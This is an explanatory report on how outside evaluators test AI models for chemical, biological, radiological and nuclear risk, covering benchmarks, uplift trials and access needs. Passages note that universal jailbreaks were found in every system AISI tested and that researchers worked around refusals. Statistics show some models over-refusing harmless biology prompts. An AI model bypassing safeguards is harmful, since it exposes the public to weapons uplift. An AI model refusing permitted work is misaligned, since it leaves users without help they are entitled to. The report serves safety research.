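# What Outside Evaluators Need to Test AI Models for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risks

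## What are third-party CBRN evaluations, and who carries them out?

Governments and AI companies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together because each can kill or injure large numbers of people. A CBRN evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make or use such a weapon, or whether the controls around the model would prevent that help. It is third-party when a body that did not develop the model designs or runs the test. University laboratories, non-profit institutes, companies and government bodies all do this work. Most of them test large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some also test specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures.

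AI companies address CBRN risk in documents called frontier safety policies. These commit the company to add safeguards, restrict who may use a model, or withhold it if tests show that it has crossed a stated threshold of ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Nearly all published policies have a CBRN threshold, but they differ considerably in the potential attackers they describe. Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Anthropic's covers people with a basic technical background and, for novel weapons, expert teams with moderate resources. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not specify an attacker. These differences matter for testing because a model that teaches a specialist nothing may still greatly help a beginner.

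Public CBRN evaluations mostly cover biology, with some chemistry. Most of the developers in Zhang's survey describe chemical and biological threats and say much less about radiological and nuclear ones. Government evaluators have a similar focus. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists chemical and biological risks among its priorities, and the US testing body, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), names biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, so some nuclear work may well go on out of public view.

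Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations from 75 public system cards (the reports that companies publish alongside new models) and found that 68% were internal. One reason to use outside evaluators is that a company that wants to sell a model has a stake in finding it safe. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent checking of company claims as the first benefit of outside tests. State evaluators can also build tests that companies cannot, because developers employ few weapons specialists and some of the relevant information is classified. Governments also want their own assessment of where AI is heading. However, AISI judged the science too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

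The law has also begun to encourage third-party evaluation, though only weakly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, both mention it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The audit doesn't have to include testing a model for weapons-related ability.

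### Three kinds of study

Evaluators run three kinds of study, and people often confuse the results. The clearest account of the differences comes from NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a description of a group that brings together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

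A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do on specified tasks. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets evaluators compare models. It may also be a red-team exercise, in which specialists probe the model freely, or an agentic evaluation, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Evaluators may test the bare model or a configured system, which includes the model and its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. A high score is fairly direct evidence that the system can do those tasks, but a low score is harder to interpret. According to NTI, a low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluators worked hard enough to get the model's best performance, an effort known as elicitation. Because a refusal can look just like an inability to answer, evaluators ask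 for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model that the developer supplies under controlled conditions with some refusals or filters removed.

A **safeguard evaluation** tests those refusals and filters. AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. It also found that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The increase is good evidence that the second model was better protected, but no evidence that it knew less biology. Anyone who removed the protection would have access to the model's full ability.

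An **uplift study** is an experiment that compares people working with AI to a control group working without it, usually with ordinary internet search. The difference in performance is the uplift. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with search alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a similar figure from the British government, which found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a difficult virology task.

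AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, and according to Transformer its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. By contrast, a 2025 study by Active Site, which also put novices in a laboratory, found no clear benefit from LLMs. One reason may be that the work requires hands-on skill that chatbots cannot supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found another reason, which was that the models frequently gave wrong advice. They also show a 2026 model making correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had erred. If they are right, the null result is partly due to the limits of mid-2025 models, and repeating the study with current ones could give a different result. More generally, an uplift result is specific to the participants, tasks, time and models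 in the study, and a small trial can miss an effect that matters.

None of the three is a measure of risk. NTI argues that getting from a test result to a change in risk requires a threat model, meaning an account of who the attacker is, where the AI is available and what steps would lead to harm. It also requires evidence that the ability in question removes a bottleneck on that path or makes the outcome worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has four steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 and are, for simplicity, independent. The whole project succeeds about 0.4% of the time. An AI that makes the third step certain to succeed will do very well on a test of that step, but the project's chance of success rises to only 0.8%. An AI that raises the fourth step's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 would still do poorly on a test of that step, but the project's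 chance of success rises tenfold, to about 4%. Knowledge benchmarks may test a step that was never the hard one. Which step is hard depends on the attacker, and detailed evidence on attackers is often secret.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

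### One question, from draft to published score

Real CBRN questions are mostly private, so a harmless invented one has to stand in for them. Suppose a group wants to know how well AI models diagnose failures in baking. It hires a professional baker as its subject-matter expert, which in CBRN work means a person with advanced training or long experience in one of the four fields. The baker writes:

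*A white loaf rose well in the tin and then sank in the middle during baking. The recipe and oven were the same as last week, when the loaf was fine, but the kitchen was six degrees warmer. What probably went wrong, and what should the baker change?*

She adds a reference answer (the dough rose for too long, because warmth speeds up yeast) and a rubric worth three points. An answer earns one point for naming the over-long rise, one for connecting it to the warm kitchen, and one for a remedy such as a shorter rise or cooler water. A multiple-choice version would be easier to mark, but AISI found that open-ended questions show much more fully what a model can do. To mark open-ended answers, someone has to specify in advance which components are essential and which alternatives also deserve credit.

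A second baker then answers the question without seeing the reference. If he blames the oven door and has a good reason, the question is ambiguous and goes back for rewriting. Reviewers also consider construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Here, they ask whether a good answer goes with being able to rescue an actual loaf or only with having read a lot about bread.

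The group then establishes human baselines by giving the finished set, say 200 questions, to professional bakers and to amateurs. It has to decide whether they may use the internet, how long they get and whether good answers earn a bonus. Each choice affects the human scores against which readers will later judge the model.

To run the test, the group uses software that sends each question to the model, records the answer and handles any tools the model uses. AISI wrote an open-source package for this called Inspect. The group tries out prompts and settings on a separate set of practice questions, because tuning them on the real questions would inflate the score. It then keeps those prompts and settings fixed and runs each question five times, since the model can answer the same question differently.

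A second language model, the autograder, marks the answers against the rubric. Human bakers mark a sample of the same answers, and if their marks differ from the autograder's, the group rewrites the grading instructions. Suppose the model's answers to the sunken-loaf question earn 3, 3, 2, 3 and 1 points over the five runs, or 80% of the available points, and the model averages 71% over all 200 questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error is 35 divided by the square root of 200, or about 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 76%. The group publishes that range with the model version, the settings, the number of runs and the human scores (64% for professionals, 30% for amateurs).

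Benchmark tooling consists of the tasks, the software that runs them, the graders, the human baselines and the reporting forms. The questions are a small part of it, and the rest needs upkeep. If the questions leak onto the web, a later model may be trained on them, which is called contamination, so careful groups keep some or all of them back as a holdout set. If every leading model scores 97%, the benchmark has reached saturation and no longer separates them. A CBRN group often cannot publish its questions, as a group testing baking knowledge could, because a good question with a good answer may be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

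The 71% is also only a capability result. To learn whether the model helps amateurs bake better bread, the group would have to test amateurs in kitchens.

### The parties, and what each wants

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR in September 2026 that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). That count covers every subject, not just CBRN.

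University laboratories build benchmarks, publish scores and join uplift trials, as Oxford and Berkeley did. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) groups academics with independent laboratories and auditors as bodies that design tests and retire outdated ones. Academics have an interest in publishing methods that others can reuse, which conflicts with keeping private the material that ought to stay so. They also tend to have limited access to the models they test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators get only black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read answers much as any customer does.

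SecureBio, an independent non-profit, concentrates on biology. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that its AI team tripled in size during 2025 and that it aims to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The second question is harder to test, and SecureBio often gets little of the time or access it wants for this work. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, but in the end received four days.

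Some third-party evaluators are companies that sell testing. Scale AI, for example, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject and Scale had the capacity to produce the questions. Scale's head of policy said that officials must be the ones to analyse the results and make policy from them, and that the company could repeat the exercise in any domain the government cares about. Scale AI elsewhere calls third-party evaluators the "backbone" of national security testing, which may be right but also serves its commercial interest.

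Government institutes evaluate models to get evidence for security decisions. The two main ones are Britain's AISI, which is the larger, and CAISSI in the US. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology firms. AISI says it has tested more than 30 models. Its chemical and biological team shares findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), a study the team ran with SecureBio. CAISSI has its own chemistry and biology team, which builds benchmarks and interprets results for national security purposes. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists no vacancies on that team. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI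 had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements.

Developers commission tests, host them and decide on what terms outsiders come in. Their view of what outsiders are for comes from the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which describes three functions:

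- Confirmation: the outsider checks the developer's own work. This can mean re-running tests, reviewing whether their design measures the right thing, or going through the whole argument from evidence to the claim that the model is safe enough.
- Robustness: the outsider tests the model with methods of its own choosing, or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would, to see whether the developer's conclusion survives.
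- Supplementation: the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra hands, for instance a biosecurity specialist who helps to design an internal test.

Only the first two functions are checks. An expert who helps a company write its own test does useful work, but the result in the system card is not an independent finding. The Frontier Model Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to carry out some robustness work, which would not be third-party evaluation in the sense used here. All three functions serve the developer's own decision process, and the developer chooses their timing and depth. AISI gives another reason for outside testing that none of these functions covers, which is that governments should know what is coming whether or not a company has asked for outside review.

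The officials who use the results, such as ministers, regulators and security agencies, mostly see leaderboards, technical reports and briefings, and rarely the tests themselves. They need an answer they can act on, and a score of 71% doesn't provide one. The NTI group therefore plans to specify what further evidence or expert review each type of finding needs before anyone uses it in a decision about safeguards or release.

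### What evaluators say they need, and what others say for them

Evaluators have published some of their needs. AISI's list, which dates from before February 2025, includes a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access for fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of tasks), technical discussions with the developer's staff, enough time, and guarantees that the company will not log the test questions. In its disclosure about Astra, SecureBio compares the four days it had with the 20 business days that AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, describes as often necessary. The evaluators in NTI's group are working towards common reporting fields so that others can reproduce or validate results.

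The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, cites several obstacles, including a shortage of people who combine deep subject knowledge with skill in elicitation, concerns about evaluators' security, and the lack of technical standards and a sustainable funding model. These are plausible, and evaluators might well agree, but the list comes from developers, who control access to the models.

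Commentators have inferred other needs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good and pay well for elite experts. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the attacker before they design a test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only legal mandates would correct the power imbalance between evaluators and companies. Commentators and evaluators agree about time and access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, makes the same complaint that AISI and SecureBio make from experience. Claims about public funding and legal mandates rest more on argument than on testimony from people who run CBRN tests.

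No published survey seems to have asked CBRN evaluators what they need. The closest studies address other questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) draws on interviews about what prevents people from evaluating social impacts. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, on how to give outsiders secure access to AI models of any kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners and touched on CBRN, but focused on the risks and opportunities of AI. The first-hand evidence on needs therefore comes from a handful of organisations, chiefly AISI and SecureBio, which already have better access than most. A university group that never got a model with reduced safeguards, or gave up on a benchmark because it lacked a chemist, has probably left no record of the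 problem.

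## What must a benchmark do before its scores say anything about risk?

A benchmark score measures how well one model did on one set of tasks. It is evidence about risk only if the tasks test an ability that an attacker would need, the score is accurate, and people with access to the model can get results with that ability. Benchmark designers have become fairly good at producing accurate scores. There is much less evidence that the tasks test abilities an attacker would need, or that people can use the models' knowledge. The largest public laboratory trial so far suggests that high scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

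### What makes a score accurate and relevant

A benchmark must first test the right ability, a property called construct validity, because careful measurement cannot make up for testing the wrong one. LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about biology research from the organisation FutureHouse, shows why this is difficult. For one part of it, ProtocolQA, the designers altered or removed steps in published laboratory protocols and asked what must change for the procedure to work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review written shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, questions whether these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. It also points out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A high score may therefore reflect skill at spotting edits more than skill at fixing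 experiments.

Evaluators can check whether higher scores go with better results in a real laboratory, but doing so is slow and expensive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) is often unestablished, since accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in the laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity-relevant tasks, recommends basing tasks on threat models informed by past attempts at bioterrorism. This helps make the tasks relevant but does not show whether scores on them predict anything.

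Scores also mean little without a human expert baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, covers the kind of practical laboratory problems that virologists solve from experience. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI, so a model that scored 40% would be nearly twice as accurate as the specialists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), scored 56.4% on the text-only questions, against 21.1% for experts.

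Those comparisons depend on what the experts were allowed to do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the novice study from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, used a baseline in which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. Virologists might do much better with a day per problem and help from colleagues.

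The question format also affects how scores should be interpreted. SecureBio recommends a version of VCT in which the answerer must select every correct statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 85% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 38% of the time (0.85 to the sixth power). Guessing succeeds one time in 64, compared with one in four on an ordinary four-option question. So an expert score of 22% doesn't mean that experts are ignorant of four-fifths of practical virology, and scores in this format shouldn't be compared directly with those from ordinary multiple-choice tests.

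A computer can mark a list of ticked statements, but open-ended answers need judgement. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark of refusals, had three language models vote on whether each answer contained the substance of what was requested. The three agreed about 96% of the time, and human and model markers agreed at a similar rate. Deciding whether an answer is correct and useful takes more expertise than this simple check.

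Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, recruited 15 experts to rate roughly 200 to 400 answers each. One of the two rating tools skipped some items because of a fault, and all three experts who started on it eventually switched to the other. Expert marking suits questions that have no single right answer, but evaluators can hardly repeat it for every new model.

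Repeated runs average out chance variation in a model's answers. Marshall and colleagues put each BioTIER prompt to each model ten times. But more runs cannot make up for too few questions. If a model averages 50% on a test of 100 questions marked right or wrong, the variance of a single mark is 0.25. Suppose 0.15 of that comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.10 from variation between runs. The standard error is then 5 percentage points after one run and 4 points after ten. Further runs cannot bring it below about 3.9 points, so evaluators would have to write more questions to reduce it further.

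Elicitation affects the score more directly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model called CWM, describes running a LAB-Bench test on genetic sequences both with and without software for analysing them. The run with software is closer to what a determined user would have. *ABC-Bench* recommends testing models as agents with search and other tools, because that is how people now use them. Evaluators can never be sure they have found the best prompt or tools, so a capability score is better read as a minimum.

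Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. In the novice study, a few participants found the exact questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level academic questions, posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. A model may have been trained on the same pages. Designers can check for leaks by comparing scores on the released questions with scores on a holdout set. A developer can also inflate a score without copying any questions, by tuning a model to do well on the metric without much improving the underlying ability.

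A benchmark also needs room above current scores. Once models score near the maximum, most of the remaining differences between them come from noise or mistakes in the answer key, and a much better model would score only slightly higher.

### When a low score rules something out

Benchmarks usually give no marks for refusals, so a model that could answer 60% of questions correctly but refuses 40% of all questions at random will score only 36%. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this problem in the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks into one number. Some newer models score lower on the index than older ones in the same family because their developers added refusals. A reader who saw only the index might conclude that those newer models were worse at biology.

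Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may also be harder or easier than the rest, so the remaining questions are a biased sample. It is better to report refusals and accuracy separately, and better still to repeat the test on a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Counting refusals also takes care. Marshall and colleagues count a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. If a model returns an empty answer, they grade its reasoning where they can recover it, and record a refusal only if there is no reasoning either. Under this rule, a technical fault could still be counted as a refusal.

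Epoch AI argues that poor performance on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas good performance is highly ambiguous. Poor performance is a good sign only if the test is sensitive and the elicitation thorough, as NTI's conditions require, and if refusals do not explain the failures. A model that still cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work under these conditions is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult experiment.

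Many low scores don't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) often include images, so a model may fail because it reads them badly, and a user who described the image in words might get a good answer. Researchers have also used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to test methods for removing such knowledge from models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower WMDP score afterwards is only a proxy and does not show that the capability has been removed completely or robustly.

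Whether low scores can rule out risk is increasingly irrelevant for the leading general-purpose models, because their scores are no longer low. Even CWM, a coding model that did no better than other open models, roughly matched human experts on VCT and on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Low scores are still useful evidence about small or specialised models, for which it can still be possible to rule out risk.

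### How the main biology benchmarks compare

The instruments below are not interchangeable. Some measure what a model can do, while BioTIER measures what it is willing to answer.

| Instrument | What it tests | Form | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical problem-solving in virology | 322 questions, often with images | Reflection AI gives GLM-5.2 56.4% and experts 21.1% on text-only questions |
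| LAB-Bench | General biology research skills | Multiple choice | Epoch AI judged it largely saturated by mid-2025 |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) | Help with the steps of a bacterial attack, including non-biological ones | 1,010 open-ended prompts | Ackerman and colleagues piloted it on one unnamed model |
| Bio Capabilities Index | Overall ability on biosecurity-relevant tasks | One number from several benchmarks | SecureBio reports a clear rise across model generations |
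| BioTIER | Refusal of dangerous requests and acceptance of harmless ones | 542 prompts | Marshall and colleagues found refusal rates from 5.6% to 96.4% on dangerous requests |

Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, in an area relevant to creating animal pathogens. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. That ranking seems right, but experts wrote VCT's questions in expert language, and a beginner might not know enough to ask them. VCT has also changed since its publication. Reflection AI gives the full set as 279 questions rather than 322, so readers should check that two scores come from the same version. SecureBio has built several related tests that it keeps private. Mueller and Donoughe say these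 include one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens.

B3 grew out of dissatisfaction with tests like these. Ackerman and colleagues object that existing benchmarks seldom connect the steps of an attack, ignore differences between attackers and leave out steps that are not biological. Existing benchmarks also mostly check whether an answer is right, even though a search engine might find it just as easily. The first of the project's three papers sets out a hierarchy of the tasks an attacker would face. The second turns the hierarchy into prompts and tests whether each prompt can reveal an advantage over ordinary search, and the third reports the pilot.

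In the pilot, the team chose an open model and worked around its refusals to get a larger sample of answers. The model still refused about 8.1% of the prompts. The team also discarded nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model mistook the name of a bacterium for a vegetable. Experts then scored each of the remaining 942 for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a typical user would accept it. These ratings give more information than a percentage of correct answers. However, they record what experts think a user could do with an answer, and nobody tested actual users.

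An index that combines tests of differing difficulty can keep rising after the easier ones have reached their ceiling, and it gives officials one trend to follow. But a rise in the Bio Capabilities Index could come from better laboratory advice or from better code for laboratory machines, and these would matter to different attackers. SecureBio itself argues that dangerous ability in biology is more likely to emerge along a spectrum than at a clear line. A single number is therefore more useful for showing the trend than for deciding when to act.

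BioTIER has the most detailed recent results. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The designers sorted them into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for everyone except specially vetted evaluators.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts, which models should refuse for the public but could answer for verified scientists.
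- Related Biology has 144 prompts on harmless topics, some of them close to the boundary, which models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two dangerous sets, more than any other model, but it also answered the smallest share of the harmless prompts. It answered 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes on the harmless set clustered near the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

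Refusal rates can also change without a new model being released. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. These shifts are far too large to be chance variation between runs. Published safeguard scores therefore need a date, because a score from last quarter may no longer apply to the product on sale.

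BioTIER does not measure how useful the answers are. A confident but wrong answer to a dangerous question gets the same mark as a correct one, so Marshall and colleagues call the result an upper limit on access to information. The capability and refusal tests are more informative together. GLM-5.2, which scored well above the experts on the text-only part of VCT, refused only about a third of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict refusals in closed models provide little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The ensemble results support this, since the model that refused least answered 95.2% of the dangerous prompts on its own, and adding five more models raised the total to only 97.5%.

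### What Epoch AI found at eight laboratories

Epoch AI's review of eight AI developers found published information about biorisk evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The finding about xAI, at least, is out of date, since Mueller and Donoughe report that it has cited SecureBio's tests. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP were the most common. Many of the other tests came with too little detail for outsiders to judge what they measured.

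Epoch AI found that publicly described benchmarks saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below experts on them in early 2023 and clearly above experts about two years later. LAB-Bench and WMDP had little room left for higher scores. VCT was the exception and still has some room, but on its text-only questions even an open-weight model now scores more than twice as high as the experts. Once models score that far above experts, the human baseline no longer helps much in interpreting their scores. A rise from 56% to 70% would show that a model had improved, but no group of people with known abilities scores at either level.

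Epoch AI also found that the companies' tests would mostly fail to persuade someone who doubts that language models can help amateurs make biological weapons. Sceptics emphasise hands-on skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Written tests don't measure hands-on skill and barely address laboratory access. However, virologists do not single out hands-on skill as the main obstacle, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories. Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because its tests could not rule this out. That is a reasonable basis for precaution, but estimating the size of the risk requires watching people use the models.

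### Do high scores carry over to people?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, give the full results of the Active Site laboratory trial. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

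They worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. They received no protocols or training in the techniques, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The LLM group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

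The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's actual rate, they calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

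The LLM group did better on other measures. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is that LLMs gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for those models and users.

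The novice study by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered many written questions over two months, alternating between having access to LLMs and having only ordinary internet resources. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one long coding task each, either with LLMs or without. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

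LLMs helped novices on seven of the eight benchmarks. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices went from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts stayed ahead on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with LLMs. The study's fourfold figure, 4.16, is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than of accuracies, because Zhang and colleagues give a confidence interval for an odds ratio. Novices' adjusted accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

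What participants had to produce explains the disagreement between the two studies better than differences between models do, because both studies used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the computer-based study, participants had to produce an answer, and anyone who copied the model's answer without understanding it would get the model's score. The models alone were already far better than novices with a search engine, so some improvement was close to guaranteed.

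The study also found that novices can draw out much of what the models know, though often not all of it. On LAB-Bench, novices with LLMs scored 42.2%, while a model alone scored 60.5%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, as novices with LLMs (27.8%) beat the best model alone (21.1%). That result deserves caution because some participants had found the exam's questions online.

In the laboratory, participants with LLMs could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled when they needed the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The models often got these wrong, and an expert might have noticed the errors. People with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because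 videos show how to hold and move things in a way that text does not.

One result from the computer-based study is consistent with this. When the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology task, the benefit of LLMs disappeared. Participants averaged 58.2% without LLMs and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of what LLMs gave beginners in 2025 was faster access to information. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

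Some of the disagreement may also be statistical. The laboratory trial was too small to measure an effect on such a rare outcome, so its main result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence of no benefit. The computer-based study also had weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had access to LLMs, which can affect how hard they try, and only ten people did most of the written work.

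Neither study shows what current models would do for a beginner. The laboratory participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since they did not test specialised biology systems or LLMs connected to automated laboratory equipment. The way people use models also changes. In their trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment may be the most useful thing to show a model.

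The two kinds of failure may not decline at the same rate. Wrong sequences and wrong materials are errors in digital work, where models have been improving and benchmarks can track the improvement. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of a mid-2025 model with a 2026 one offers some support for this. The other kind of failure is poor manual technique, and a model's score on VCT gives little indication of whether it can teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them.

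A single laboratory trial also cannot show how benchmark scores relate to human success. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with models of different ability and see whether the benefit grows with the scores. Epoch AI has suggested running such studies regularly, for example every six months. They would have to be larger than Hong and colleagues' trial or use easier tasks. If 6.6% of people succeed without LLMs, then by a standard approximation a trial would need about 310 participants in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

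## Which kinds of expertise are needed, and where are they missing?

A CBRN evaluation draws on four kinds of expertise: the science of the weapon, practical laboratory skill, an understanding of how violent groups operate, and skill in measuring what AI models can do. Few people are likely to have all four, so evaluators have to build teams. This is easiest in biology, which has the most benchmarks and the most active evaluators. It is hardest for radiological and nuclear weapons, because there are few specialists and much of what they know is secret. The one large study to cover all four CBRN domains found that the model it tested made a material difference only in the radiological domain, for which no public benchmark seems to exist.

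### What the experts do

Evaluators need experts before anyone writes a test question, because someone has to define the threat model. A chemist can say how difficult a technical step is, but someone who studies terrorism or organised crime is needed to judge whether the sort of person who might attempt it would persevere or get caught.

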